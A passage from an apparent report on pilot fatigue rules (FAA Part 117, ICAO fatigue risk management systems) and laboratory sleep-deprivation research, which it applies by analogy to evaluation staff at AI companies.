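The FAA took years to settle how inspectors should judge airlines' reports of extended duties. In *Title 14 CFR Part 117 Flight Duty Period and Flight Time Limitation* (2026), a notice that took effect in January 2026, it told them to look beyond the event that caused the delay. For example, an airline that failed to check a forecast of a severe storm could have foreseen the storm, even if it did not. Inspectors should also ask whether the airline could have avoided the extension by changing the crew. The airline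 says whether it foresaw the event, and the FAA decides whether the circumstances were within the airline's control. Inspectors do not have to enter a report in the FAA's tracking system if it needs no follow-up, so the system will not show how often airlines extend duties.

The FAA had wanted to go further by checking whether schedules were realistic. Its 2010 proposal would have required an airline's scheduled flight duty periods to be at least 95 percent consistent with the actual ones. UPS objected that a mismatch did not affect safety or fatigue, and suggested comparing duties with the legal maximum instead. Several pilots' unions wanted the test to cover individual flights too, because an airline could hide a flight that always ran late by pairing it with different flights.

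The FAA dropped the test and kept a reporting requirement only for duties that exceed the legal limits. It described the provisions it dropped, including this one, as too costly or impractical. An airline can therefore schedule a 10-hour duty that regularly takes 13 hours without filing a report, as long as 13 hours is within the table's limit. UPS had a point, since a 13-hour duty is equally tiring whether it was scheduled for 10 hours or 13. But the FAA expects pilots to judge at the start of a duty whether they can complete it safely, and they cannot do that well if the schedule is wrong.

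### Deciding whether a pilot is fit to fly

Part 117 makes airlines and pilots jointly responsible for rest, and it requires every pilot to state in writing before each flight that he or she is fit for duty. The statement is required each time because a pilot who was alert at the start of duty may be dangerously tired by a later flight. Pilots who report that they are too fatigued may not fly, and the airline may not let them continue on duty.

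The original proposal gave airlines a larger role. Among other things, they would have had to:

- assess pilots when they reported for work, and stop any who showed signs of fatigue from flying;
- have a trained person evaluate a pilot after a colleague reported concerns, which colleagues would have had to do;
- run an audit programme to monitor whether pilots were arriving fit for duty.

Airlines argued that there was no objective standard for measuring fatigue, that nobody could tell at the start of a duty how tired a pilot would be at the end, and that they had no qualified staff at remote airports to evaluate pilots. The FAA agreed there was no workable standard and removed all these requirements. It still thought people could recognise some signs of fatigue, and encouraged airlines and colleagues to act on them voluntarily.

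This leaves the decision mostly to the person whose judgement fatigue may have impaired. Boeing and a union of private-jet pilots raised this problem, and Boeing suggested that the test include facts such as the time of day and how much the pilot had slept in the past 24 hours. The FAA replied that annual training would improve pilots' ability to assess themselves. That training must also cover crew schedulers and their direct managers, but not a chief executive whose decisions affect schedules only indirectly. The FAA cited no evidence that training corrects tired people's tendency to overestimate their alertness. Boeing's suggestion would have given pilots something more definite to go on than how they felt, though it would not have measured fatigue either.

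Pilots may also know they are tired and fly anyway. In a survey that the workplace-safety institute cited in its comments, 22 percent of pilots at large operators in Alaska said they decided to fly while fatigued weekly or monthly. Three pilots' unions wanted the rule to prohibit retaliation against anyone who reported fatigue. The FAA declined, saying that an airline was entitled to investigate the cause and to act if the pilot was responsible. In its December 2009 policy, Colgan threatened to ignore fatigue calls from pilots who had misused their time off. Part 117 would have prohibited that, but Colgan could still have disciplined those pilots afterwards.

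### What the FAA expected the rule to cost and save

The FAA estimated that the rule would cost $390 million. Changes to flight operations accounted for $236 million of this, places to sleep on aircraft for $138 million and training for $16 million. It put the benefits over ten years at $376 million in its base case and $716 million in its high case. These are undiscounted figures, which treat a dollar saved in ten years' time as worth the same as a dollar spent now. Discounting gives less weight to later amounts:

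| | Costs | Benefits, base case | Benefits, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted | $390m | $376m | $716m |
| Discounted at 3 percent a year | $338m | $311m | $593m |
| Discounted at 7 percent a year | $297m | $247m | $470m |

In the base case, the costs exceed the benefits at every discount rate. The gap grows from $14 million without discounting to $50 million at 7 percent, because airlines had to pay for the rest facilities before the benefits began. The FAA argued that benefits it had not quantified were enough to cover the gap. This is plausible because the gap is fairly small, but nobody can check it without figures for those benefits. On the FAA's own numbers, the case for the rule was close and depended on how many accidents it would prevent.

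The rule also shortened some required rest periods. Under the old rules, a charter pilot who flew for nine hours in a two-pilot crew needed 18 hours of rest afterwards, whereas Part 117 requires 10. The FAA justified the change by saying it had no data showing that pilots always needed that much rest to recover from a single duty period.

### Why cargo flights are exempt

The 2010 proposal covered both cargo and passenger flights. Cargo airlines objected that a cargo accident would mainly destroy property, whereas a passenger accident could kill many people. They also said that their pilots flew fewer hours than passenger pilots, and that the airlines had spent millions of dollars on rooms where crews could sleep while workers sorted the packages.

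The FAA left cargo out because of the cost. It estimated that covering cargo flights would cost $306 million, while preventing one fatal cargo accident would be worth $20 million to $33 million, depending on the number of crew members on board. On those figures, the rule would have had to prevent roughly 9 to 15 fatal cargo accidents to pay for itself. The FAA had done something similar in 2007, when it excluded many cargo aircraft from much of a rule on long-distance flights, also because of the cost.

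The physiological case for exempting cargo airlines is weak. The NTSB had told the FAA that "science cannot support the notion of allowing longer duty hours for certain subgroups", and several pilots' unions also wanted a single standard. When the FAA refused to exempt passenger charter flights, it similarly argued that pilots do not become less tired because they work for a different kind of airline. It described 16-hour duty periods for minimum-size crews as almost always unsafe for passenger flights. A cargo airline still under the old rules can schedule two pilots for a 16-hour duty period starting at 1 a.m., when passenger pilots would be limited to nine hours. UPS complained that a nine-hour limit would cut the existing maximum by 44 percent.

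The cargo exemption makes sense only if the purpose of the rule is to save the most lives for the money. Even then, the value the FAA assigns to preventing a cargo accident varies with the number of crew on board and does not appear to count deaths on the ground, like the one in Clarence Center. The same calculation would favour strict limits at an AI company if its staff can prevent accidents on the scale its safety framework describes. But it would require an estimate, which nobody has, of how many such accidents rested staff would prevent.

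Cargo airlines may adopt Part 117 voluntarily, but they cannot pick whichever limits are more convenient for each flight. An airline must apply Part 117 to all its cargo flights under government contract, all its other cargo flights, or both. The FAA published a supplementary analysis of the cargo exemption in 2014 and kept it. The voluntary option was still in the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes them, in December 2025. The older limits for domestic flights, in eCFR's *Flight Time Limitations and Rest Requirements* (1985), also remained in force alongside Part 117 in August 2026.

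## How a fatigue risk management system works

A fixed limit stays the same no matter how hard a route is or how well its pilots sleep. The Dutch aerospace research centre NLR describes fixed limits as a single defensive strategy in which anything inside the limit counts as safe and anything outside it as unsafe. Pilots can still lose alertness within the limits. ALPA, a North American pilots' union, reports in *NASA Study Highlights Short-Haul Pilot Fatigue Issues* (2026) that short-haul pilots' alertness and performance fell slightly but significantly on trips that disrupted the body clock, even with fixed limits and the airline's own precautions in place.

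According to ICAO's *Manual for the Oversight of Fatigue Management Approaches* (Doc 9966, 2016), a guide for regulators, a regulator using the prescriptive method sets fixed limits by predicting how tiring a type of work will generally be, whereas an airline with a fatigue risk management system (FRMS) manages the fatigue its own crews actually experience. An airline under fixed limits does not have to collect data on fatigue until a problem comes to light. With an FRMS, it must look for problems before it introduces a schedule and keep measuring fatigue once crews are flying it.

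### What the regulator approves

ICAO's standards require every state to set fixed limits for airline crews, but each state decides whether to allow FRMSs as well. Where a state allows them, an airline can use one for all of its flights, some of them or none, and any flight outside the system stays under the fixed limits. ICAO accepts that an FRMS may not be worth its cost for low-risk flights that are already within the limits.

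Crews under an FRMS still have maximum duty times and minimum rest periods, but the airline proposes its own figures for each operation. The regulator approves them only if the airline shows that they will be at least as safe as the ordinary limits. Accidents are too rare for an airline to show this by counting them, so in practice it has to compare measures such as sleep, alertness and reaction times. The regulator monitors a trial before it approves the system, and it can later tighten the airline's limits or demand extra measurements.

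US airlines must also have a fatigue risk management plan, which is simpler than an FRMS. The law that Congress passed in August 2010 requires a plan from every airline operating under the FAA's main airline rules, including the cargo airlines that Part 117 exempts. The plan sets out the limits that apply to the airline's pilots, a rest scheme, annual fatigue training and a way to check whether the plan works. The airline must update it every two years. The FAA accepts or rejects the plan, but acceptance does not allow the airline to exceed any limit. An airline that wants to exceed the limits can apply for approval of a full FRMS.

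### The four components

ICAO divides an FRMS into policy and documentation, fatigue risk management processes, safety assurance, and promotion. The risk management processes are the day-to-day work of finding and reducing fatigue, and safety assurance is how the airline checks whether this work is succeeding.

The policy states which flights the system covers, the level of safety the airline and the regulator have agreed on, and how the airline will measure it. The policy must commit managers to providing enough resources and supporting honest reporting, and the airline's accountable executive must sign it. The airline also keeps records of planned and actual working times, the reasons for any differences, and what it did about the hazards it found.

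Promotion means training and communication. Crews and schedulers need training, and so do the people who allocate money and staff, including the accountable executive. This goes further than the training rule in Part 117. It makes sense for ICAO to include senior people, because it holds the managers who control schedules and resources mainly responsible for managing fatigue.

### From the roster to the measurements and back

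The risk management processes form a loop. The airline monitors fatigue, identifies hazards, assesses the risk, takes measures to reduce it, and monitors again to see whether they worked.

For a new roster, the loop starts with a prediction of how tiring it will be. Planners can draw on experience of similar duties, scheduling rules based on sleep research, and software that estimates fatigue from working hours using equations for sleep and the body clock. The software is optional. ICAO considers it most reliable for predicting which of two schedules will be more tiring, and tells airlines not to base a decision on its results alone.

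Once crews are flying the roster, the airline can measure how tired they are. The cheapest method is a sleep diary, in which pilots record when they slept and how well. A wrist monitor gives a more objective estimate of sleep by recording movement, typically every minute, but it cannot distinguish sleep from lying still. Electrodes on the scalp and face are the most accurate, but they are expensive and intrusive, so ICAO expects airlines to use them only in rare cases where the risk is high or uncertain. *Mitigating and Monitoring Flight Crew Fatigue on a Westward Ultra-Long-Range Flight* (2014), for example, followed 52 pilots who kept diaries and wore wrist monitors before, during and after a trip. At key times in flight, they also rated their fatigue and sleepiness and took a five-minute reaction test.

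All these measurements have weaknesses. Ratings depend on the judgement of people who may be too tired to judge well. Reaction tests avoid that problem, but ICAO acknowledges that researchers know little about how the results relate to more complex tasks or to team performance.

Airlines also learn from fatigue reports and incidents. A fatigue report should cover the person's sleep over at least the past three days, the time of day, a rating of sleepiness and the person's explanation of what happened. After an incident, ICAO treats fatigue as a contributing factor if the person was probably fatigued, did something that helped cause the event, and behaved as a fatigued person might. This is close to the test Hersman wanted the NTSB to apply to the Colgan crash. The test is easier to defend in an FRMS, where the purpose is to improve schedules and a mistaken finding does relatively little harm.

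The airline then has to rate the risk. The usual method of combining an outcome's severity with its likelihood works badly for fatigue, because the worst foreseeable result of a mistake in a safety-critical task is always catastrophic. ICAO points out that severity depends on the task. Falling asleep during routine office work poses no immediate danger, but falling asleep on the flight deck can cause an accident. For evaluation staff at an AI company, though, office work is safety-critical.

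Another method is to count the factors that make a duty tiring. ICAO gives the example of a short-haul airline's flight from Cologne to Tenerife and back, for which the crew reports at 4 p.m. and finishes at 3 a.m. The airline first counted the factors that could apply in the worst case, and then those that would remain after it changed the schedule:

| Type of factor | Worst case | After changes |
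|---|---|---|
| Sleep debt | 4 | 1 |
| Time awake and on duty | 3 | 3 |
| Body clock | 3 | 2 |
| Workload | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 6 |

Under the airline's scheme, a duty with more than nine factors is unacceptable. The airline removed five by making three changes: pilots could not finish after midnight on the previous day, their preceding duties had to be late, and nobody could use the flight for training. That left six, which was acceptable as long as the airline monitored the duty and kept the remaining factors as low as it reasonably could. Under the FAA's table, a two-pilot crew that had had the required rest could work up to 12 hours from the same starting time, whether its preceding duties had been early or late.

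The score is crude because it gives each factor one point, although ICAO considers sleep debt more important than workload. Some factors also overlap, so a pilot who has been awake for seven hours before reporting for duty gets one point for exceeding two hours and another for exceeding six. Each airline sets its own thresholds. The method is most useful for showing planners which parts of a schedule they could change.

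Measuring fatigue again after a change can show which changes are worth making. Air New Zealand found that adding a fourth pilot on its Auckland–Los Angeles route kept crews more alert than an extra night of rest at the destination, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Lessons From the Dawn of Ultra-long-range Flight* (2005). In a survey of 500 American Airlines pilots described by NASA (2021), those due to land the aircraft reported sleeping more and better, and feeling more alert at the start of descent, when they took the second rest break of the flight rather than the third. *Managing the challenge of fatigue for pilots operating ultra-long range flights* (2024) reports that researchers collected data on the Auckland–Chicago route when flights started and again when the number of pilots changed.

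### Indicators, and the group that reviews them

A safety performance indicator is a figure the airline tracks to see whether it is controlling fatigue. It might be the number of duties that exceed the planned maximum, the number that end in the window of circadian low, or the number of fatigue reports about a route. The airline agrees its indicators with the regulator and sets a target for each, such as no more than ten duties over the maximum in a month. If it misses a target, it goes back to the risk assessment and considers new measures.

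ICAO also suggests counting duties that end at least 30 minutes late. An airline that does this would notice an unrealistic schedule within a month or so. The FAA, however, dropped a similar check from Part 117.

An airline can misjudge fatigue if it looks at only one indicator. Few fatigue reports may mean that crews are well rested or that they are afraid to report. ICAO tells regulators that an absence of reports may be a sign that the airline is unable or unwilling to support proper reporting.

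ICAO recommends, but does not require, that a Fatigue Safety Action Group coordinate this work. The group includes managers, schedulers and crew representatives, and consults scientists, statisticians and doctors when needed. It analyses fatigue reports, recommends changes and tells staff what it decided, including its reasons when it takes no action. In a small airline one person may fill two of these roles, for example if the chief pilot also draws up the rosters. The government inspector is not a member but may attend meetings and follow up on what the group agreed to do. A separate part of the airline must audit the group's work.

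### Singapore Airlines and easyJet

Singapore Airlines made its first non-stop flight to Los Angeles on 3 February 2004, FlightGlobal reported, and started daily flights to New York that June. The New York flights averaged about 18.5 hours in the air and 20.5 hours on duty. Both figures exceed what Part 117 later allowed, even for four pilots with a bunk.

Regulators, pilots and managers in Singapore had spent six years preparing for these flights. Airbus, Boeing and the Flight Safety Foundation sponsored the workshops of an international committee, which recommended that airlines use validated models to predict alertness on each route and then monitor crews in flight. It also recommended that regulators approve each pair of cities separately. Singapore's regulator kept its existing limits and rest requirements and changed only those that affected the flights. The main precaution was to carry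 two full crews, who took turns sleeping in bunks, according to FlightGlobal.

Researchers then measured the pilots' sleep, alertness and reaction times. Typical results were no worse than those from earlier studies of long-range flights, which last 12 to 16 hours. But sleep in flight varied widely between pilots, from less than one hour to more than five. It was lighter than sleep at home, and turbulence disturbed it more than anything else.

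These results are good evidence that the new flights were no more tiring for a typical pilot than flights regulators already allowed. They do not establish that either kind of flight was safe, and typical results are little guide to the fatigue of a pilot who slept for less than an hour. Pilots who volunteer for studies may also differ from those who do not. Philippa Gander, a sleep researcher at Massey University in New Zealand, said that about 30 percent of pilots had declined to take part in studies over many years. Jarnail Singh, who chaired the regulator's task force, wanted studies across several airlines to establish what level of fatigue was acceptable on any type of flight.

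The British airline easyJet used the same approach to change a short-haul roster. Its pilots had worked six days on and three days off. Supervised by the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the airline tried five early duties, two days off, five late duties and four days off, which British limits would not normally have permitted. The new roster reduced the problems pilots reported and the number of times flight data showed an aircraft outside its normal operating values, David Learmount reported for FlightGlobal. In a survey, 93 percent of pilots said they felt less fatigued. The CAA let easyJet use the roster permanently at all 14 of its bases, although it was still examining differences in fatigue between them, FlightGlobal reported.

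The trial suggests that a fixed limit can rule out a less tiring schedule. It is weaker evidence about why the new roster was better, because that roster also gave pilots slightly less work. They were on duty 10 days in every 16 (62.5 percent), compared with 67 percent of days under the old roster. The airline has kept taking measurements. CAA material describes a study of crew performance every two years, which in 2013 included tests of melatonin, a hormone researchers use to track shifts in the body clock.

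### What the system depends on

An FRMS cannot work unless staff report fatigue honestly. ICAO asks airlines to make report forms easy to complete, set clear rules on confidentiality, analyse reports regularly and tell staff what happened as a result. It wants reports from staff who were too tired to start or finish a duty, and from those who finished but thought they had been less safe than they should have been.

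Protection from punishment for reporting fatigue has limits. In what aviation specialists call a "just culture", an employer does not punish honest mistakes but may still act against recklessness. ICAO expects airlines to explain where protection ends. Colgan limited it in a damaging way when it threatened to reject some fatigue calls. In a working FRMS, if a pilot had called in fatigued after sleeping badly in the crew room, managers would have learned that pilots had nowhere suitable to sleep.

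The airline also has to persuade people to share data about their sleep at home. ICAO asks whether employees are really free to refuse, and warns that they will stop cooperating if they doubt that the purpose is safety. It recommends a survey response rate above 70 percent, and notes that the rate tends to fall if an airline surveys people too often.

Even willing staff cannot provide enough data if their work rarely repeats. An airline that flies a route daily has hundreds of similar duties a year, so it can change one thing and compare the results. A company that releases a few AI models a year, each on a different schedule, would have far less to compare.

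Finally, the regulator must be able to judge the airline's evidence. Its inspectors need to know, for example, what a wrist monitor can and cannot measure, and whether an indicator would reveal a real problem. ICAO's *Fatigue Risk Management Systems* (2012) says that before allowing FRMSs, a state should consider whether its oversight system is mature enough and whether it has adequate resources. A regulator without specialists can still check duty records, so it may protect pilots better by enforcing fixed limits.

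### Criticisms and replies

In *Fatigue Management* (2025), a working paper for ICAO's Assembly, ICAO members Oman and Bolivia, along with several international bodies, complained that ICAO's guidance covers the "what and why" but offers little on how to put it into practice. They wanted help with basic questions. One was how much fatigue endangers a flight, which is much the same question that Singh had raised 20 years earlier. Another was how to judge whether an FRMS is as safe as fixed limits, which regulators have to do every time they approve one.

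Airlines have some practical help. The *Fatigue Management Guide for Airline Operators* (2015), which ICAO wrote with the airlines' trade association (IATA) and the international pilots' federation (IFALPA), includes examples of monitoring processes and indicators. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has published research concluding that a standard sleepiness scale can serve as a safety performance metric. ICAO also has a reason to leave details to each airline, since the system is supposed to fit local conditions. But the examples do not specify how much fatigue is too much, and IFALPA was itself among the bodies that complained in 2025. They asked for experts to review the manual, not for ICAO to abandon FRMSs, and pointed out that managing fatigue under fixed limits also takes technical expertise.

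Unions have a different complaint, that airlines collect fatigue reports but do not act on them. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) surveyed 46 airlines in 25 countries in 2024. Its *Study of ICAO SARP Annex 6, Part 1 Fatigue Prevention Measures* reported low confidence in reporting systems and a gap between fatigue reports and corrective action. The answers came from aircrew and union representatives, so they are better evidence of what staff believe than of what airlines do. The ITF still thought airlines could solve these problems within ICAO's existing framework if they protected people who reported fatigue and acted on what they learned.

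An airline can also have an FRMS that exists mainly on paper. In *Developing a Safety Management System for Fatigue Related Risks in easyJet*, Stewart, Koornneef and colleagues (2009) distinguished being "paper safe" from being safe. They warned that the industry could repeat the mistake of early Australian systems, which relied too heavily on predictive models. They also found that users of easyJet's system wanted it to label each duty safe or unsafe. Fixed limits already divide duties this way, and an FRMS is supposed to overcome that weakness.

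Stewart and colleagues argued that an airline will invest in an FRMS only if doing so benefits it more than following the fixed limits, and that loose limits make simply complying more attractive. They proposed that regulators audit each airline's FRMS and relax that airline's limits in proportion to how credible the system is.

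## Laboratory experiments on sleep loss, and the models that predict fatigue

An airline with an FRMS can measure its crews' fatigue with reaction tests and predict it with software. Sleep researchers developed both in laboratories, where they control how long people sleep and record how well those people perform. If they randomly assign people to short or normal nights of sleep, a difference in performance between the groups is good evidence that sleep caused it. But most laboratory tasks are short and much simpler than judging whether an AI model is safe to release.

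The standard task is the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT). For ten minutes, a person watches a screen and responds as quickly as possible to signals that appear at unpredictable intervals. Researchers count a response slower than half a second as a lapse. The test requires almost no skill, so people improve little with practice, and researchers can repeat it every two hours for weeks.

### Sleep loss compared with alcohol

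Dawson and Reid (1997) reported in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* that moderate fatigue impaired performance more than alcohol at the legal limit did. People often shorten this to the claim that being awake for 17 hours is like being legally drunk.

Later Australian researchers made the comparison on a wider range of tasks, from simple reactions to logical reasoning. They tested people at intervals during 28 hours without sleep, and tested the same people after increasing doses of alcohol, up to a blood alcohol level of 0.1 percent. In one experiment with transport and army personnel, participants who had been awake for 17 to 19 hours did as badly on some tests as they did at 0.05 percent, or worse. Some of their responses were up to 50 percent slower. After more hours awake, they performed as badly as at 0.1 percent.

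*Is 17 Hours Awake Really Like Being Legally Drunk?*, a secondary account of this research from soon.works, points out that equal test scores do not imply equal accident risk. It adds that the samples were small, and that 0.05 percent is the driving limit in Australia and much of Europe but is below the general limit in the United States.

The comparison also depends on what researchers measure. In the experiment *Ethanol and sleep loss*, participants received four different doses of either alcohol or sleep loss. An hour of lost sleep affected how quickly people fell asleep during the day 2.7 times as much as a gram of alcohol per kilogram of body weight did, but the two affected PVT reaction times equally. So no single blood alcohol level corresponds to a given number of hours awake. The experiments do show that impairment can begin while many office workers are still up, since someone who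 gets up at 7 a.m. has been awake for 17 hours at midnight.

### Two weeks of short nights

In a release sprint, people are probably more likely to lose a few hours' sleep every night than to miss a whole night. *Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003) describes a well-known experiment on this pattern. Healthy adults aged 21 to 38 lived in a laboratory for 20 days. After three nights with eight hours in bed, each person was randomly assigned to four, six or eight hours for the next 14 nights. The two shorter schedules had 13 people each and the eight-hour schedule had nine. Everyone got up at 7:30 a.m., took the PVT every two hours and could not nap.

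Participants given four hours in bed slept about 3.9 hours a night (97 percent of that time), those given six hours slept about 5.5 (91 percent), and those given eight hours slept about 6.7 (84 percent).

Lapses increased over the two weeks in both of the shorter groups, faster in the four-hour group, with no sign that people were adapting. Even the eight-hour group got slightly worse. The researchers also kept a separate group awake for three nights, and concluded that two weeks with six hours or less in bed produced deficits as large as those from up to two nights without sleep. Only the four-hour group reached that level, according to soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*. Six hours in bed, a schedule many people keep by choice, produced deficits equal to those from one sleepless night, both in lapses and on a test of working memory (the ability to hold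 information in mind while using it).

The participants largely failed to notice their decline. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose when the short nights began but only slightly after that, while their lapses kept increasing. The ratings did not clearly distinguish people who had four hours in bed from people who had six. The introduction to *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* describes a similar pattern in other experiments, with a clear rise in sleepiness after the first short night and a modest one over the following days. People on short sleep know that they are sleepy, but they misjudge how much worse they are performing than they were a week earlier.

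Experiments have produced different results on how steadily performance declines when sleep loss is milder. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), 66 volunteers spent three, five, seven or nine hours in bed for seven nights. The three-hour group's lapses increased steadily, but in the five- and seven-hour groups reaction speed fell and then seemed to level off. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* suggests that a week may have been too short to show the full effect. Its participants slept on schedules of 5 or 6.5 hours, and in the first week lapses increased at almost the same rate in both groups. In the second week, the five-hour group's lapses increased about 2.7 times as fast as in the first, while the 6.5-hour group's rate stayed about the same. A manager who checked on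 a team after the first week of a sprint could therefore underestimate how much its performance would decline in the second.

How quickly people lose sleep matters too. Van Dongen and colleagues discuss an experiment by Drake and colleagues in which people lost a total of about eight hours of sleep over one, two or four nights. Performance suffered most when they lost it all in one night and least when they spread it over four. So a team that must lose some sleep before a deadline would do better to spread the loss over several nights than to work through a whole night.

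In *Neurobehavioral Dynamics Following Chronic Sleep Restriction*, Banks, Van Dongen and colleagues (2010) limited 142 adults to four hours in bed for five nights, then allowed them one recovery night of up to ten hours. A comparison group of 17 had ten hours in bed every night. The researchers concluded that full recovery might require a longer sleep or several nights.

Sleep loss also impairs some people much more than others. Van Dongen and colleagues kept 15 people awake for 36 hours on two occasions, two to four weeks apart. Those who did badly the first time usually did badly again, and stable differences between people accounted for 79 to 96 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the test. Some employees who say they cope well with little sleep may therefore be right, but people judge their own decline poorly, so a company cannot find out which ones by asking them.

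### Attention, reasoning and new information

Sleep loss affects some abilities much more than others. Lim and Dinges's 2010 meta-analysis of experiments on short-term sleep deprivation found a large effect on lapses of attention, but only a small effect on the accuracy of reasoning that could be due to chance. Individual experiments show a similar difference between simple and complex tasks. In *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance*, 36 people had ten hours a night for sleep during one week in a laboratory and six hours a night during another. They stayed awake for about 40 hours after each week. Sleep loss harmed their attention more than their working memory. *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day*, which used smartphone tests, also found the largest effect on simple attention.

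Even the effect on attention does not appear in every experiment. In *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol*, average PVT reaction times slowed from 286 to 316 milliseconds after sleep deprivation. But the number of lapses barely changed, and scores on a working-memory task did not fall. Participants also became faster on several other tests, perhaps because of practice, which could have hidden some of the harm.

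These results may not carry over to evaluating AI models, because a typical reasoning test supplies all the relevant information and keeps the rules the same throughout. Someone evaluating a model has to take in and remember a lot of new material, and sleep loss interferes with that. The meta-analyses in *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* found that losing sleep before learning something reduced memory of it by an average of 0.62 standard deviations, while losing sleep afterwards reduced it by 0.28. An analyst who reads test logs after a sleepless night may therefore remember less of them at the review meeting, even after catching up on sleep.

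Sleep-deprived people also have trouble changing a decision when the facts change. Whitney and colleagues called this "feedback blunting" in 2015. Researchers study it with reversal learning, in which a participant learns by trial and error which choices are rewarded, and the experimenters then reverse the rule without warning. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* summarises findings that people are worse at adjusting after total sleep deprivation, and that their skin responds less strongly to the outcomes of their choices.

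The review *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* describes a similar result from a gambling task in which some decks of cards are better than others in the long run. Sleep-deprived players are slower to learn which decks to choose. The review compares them to people with amnesia, who can reason well but struggle to connect a choice with its outcome and use that connection the next time they choose.

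This matters when test results are unexpected. Suppose an evaluator has watched a model fail at cyberattack tasks for two weeks and has drafted a finding that the model is below the company's threshold. On the last evening, a colleague discovers that a faulty tool caused most of the failures. It is easy to work out that the old results no longer support the finding, but the evaluator has to recognise that the discovery undermines the draft and then go back over two weeks of work. A tired person might instead fix the tool, rerun one task and leave the conclusion as it was. The draft's reasoning could still be valid at every step, but it would rest on the false premise that the failures reflected the model's ability.

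The experiments do not test this situation directly. Their participants got simple feedback soon after each choice, whereas an evaluator can spend an hour thinking about what a log means. Much of the evidence also comes from people who had missed at least one night's sleep. According to *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, such experiments are more common partly because they often produce large effects in less time.

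Less severe sleep loss may have a different effect. The participants in *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* had slept too little for several nights. They favoured choices that brought an immediate reward and seemed to put less effort into combining feedback over time, but they still responded to good outcomes. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* reports that people used negative feedback less well after only eight hours of deprivation, while the effects on attention appeared consistently after 15 to 20 hours. If that result holds up, a test of attention could miss an early problem with using negative feedback. Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues (2026), in *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, found that a short sleep reversed only part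 of the change in decision-making, so a nap may not be enough to fix the problem.

### A programming task after a night awake

*Need for Sleep* (Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues, 2018) tested sleep loss on a task closer to the work of an AI company. The researchers recruited 45 final-year computer science students at the University of Basilicata in Italy. Twenty-three agreed to stay awake the night before the experiment, and the other 22 slept normally, for an average of 6.5 hours. Starting at 9 a.m., each student had 90 minutes to write a program that translates English into Pig Latin, a children's word game. The researchers ran each program through 13 checks that the students had not seen.

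The rested students' programs passed 28.6 percent of the checks on average, and the sleep-deprived students' programs passed 14.4 percent. The claim that a night without sleep halves the quality of code is based on this result, but the score measures how much of the program worked after 90 minutes, so a student who wrote correct code slowly would also have scored badly. The difference between slow work and wrong work matters to an AI company because managers can see that an analysis is late but may not see that a finished one is wrong. In an unplanned analysis, the sleep-deprived students spent more of their edits correcting slips in the code, which is some evidence of carelessness.

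The students also chose their own groups, so those willing to miss a night's sleep may have differed from the others in ways that affected their work. The two groups had similar grades and experience, so such differences are less likely to explain the whole gap. The students also knew the study was about sleep.

Nobody watched the students overnight, so the researchers used the PVT to check whether they had stayed awake. They excluded eight of the 23 who did better on at least one measure than they had when rested, but including those eight hardly changed the result. The students reported having been awake for a median of 18 hours, which is puzzling because a student awake for 18 hours at 9 a.m. must have woken at 3 p.m. the day before. Some may have napped or misreported.

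The result is good evidence that sleep loss can harm programming, but with so few students, the true effect could be anywhere from small to very large. The students averaged only half a year of professional experience, and even the rested ones failed most of the checks. The experiment also did not test the shortened sleep that is likely in a release sprint.

### Calculating sleep pressure

To predict how tired a schedule will make people, researchers need a model of how sleep loss builds up and wears off. The best known is the two-process model, which the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. Its two processes are the sleep drive, which researchers also call sleep pressure, and the body clock. Skeldon, Dijk and Derks (2013), in *Mathematical Models for Sleep-Wake Dynamics*, set out the equations for sleep pressure, which runs from 0 to 1:

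- **Awake:** S = 1 − (1 − S₀) × e^(−t/18.2)
- **Asleep:** S = S₀ × e^(−t/4.2)

S₀ is the pressure at the start of the period, and t is the number of hours since then. The time constants are 18.2 and 4.2 hours. After 18.2 hours awake, pressure has risen about 63 percent of the way from S₀ to its maximum of 1. After 4.2 hours asleep, it has fallen about 63 percent from S₀.

The body clock adds a daily wave to the levels of pressure at which a person falls asleep and wakes up. In the simplest version, it is a 24-hour sine wave. Researchers often estimate sleepiness by subtracting the wave from the pressure, so the same pressure makes someone sleepier at 4 a.m. than at 8 p.m. The wave repeats every day, so researchers can leave it out when they compare the same time on different days.

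Someone who sleeps from 11:30 p.m. to 7:30 a.m. every night settles into a cycle. Pressure is 0.093 on waking, rises to 0.623 over 16 hours awake, and falls back to 0.093 after eight hours' sleep. Suppose this person starts going to bed at 2:30 a.m. and still gets up at 7:30. On the first late evening, pressure reaches 0.681 after 19 hours awake. Five hours of sleep multiply it by 0.304, so the person wakes at 0.207 instead of 0.093. Repeating the calculation for a week gives these values:

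| | Pressure on waking | Pressure at bedtime that night |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours every night | 0.093 | 0.623 |
| After 1 five-hour night | 0.207 | 0.721 |
| After 2 | 0.219 | 0.725 |
| After 3 | 0.220 | 0.726 |
| After 7 | 0.221 | 0.726 |

Almost all the increase in sleep pressure comes from the first short night, and by the third morning the pressure has nearly stopped rising. The rise levels off because five hours of sleep remove about 70 percent of whatever pressure a person has, so the overnight drop is larger when pressure is higher. Pressure also rises more slowly during the day if it starts higher. Together, these effects close 89 percent of the remaining gap to the level where pressure settles every 24 hours.

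The new level is still high. At bedtime, the person has as much sleep pressure as someone who slept eight hours and then stayed awake for almost 22 hours. But according to the model, the seventh day of short sleep is no worse than the third.

### Why performance kept getting worse

Van Dongen and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for their own participants. The model predicted that average pressure during the day would settle within a few days, at 133 percent of normal in the four-hour group and 112 percent in the six-hour group. But the participants' lapses kept rising for two weeks.

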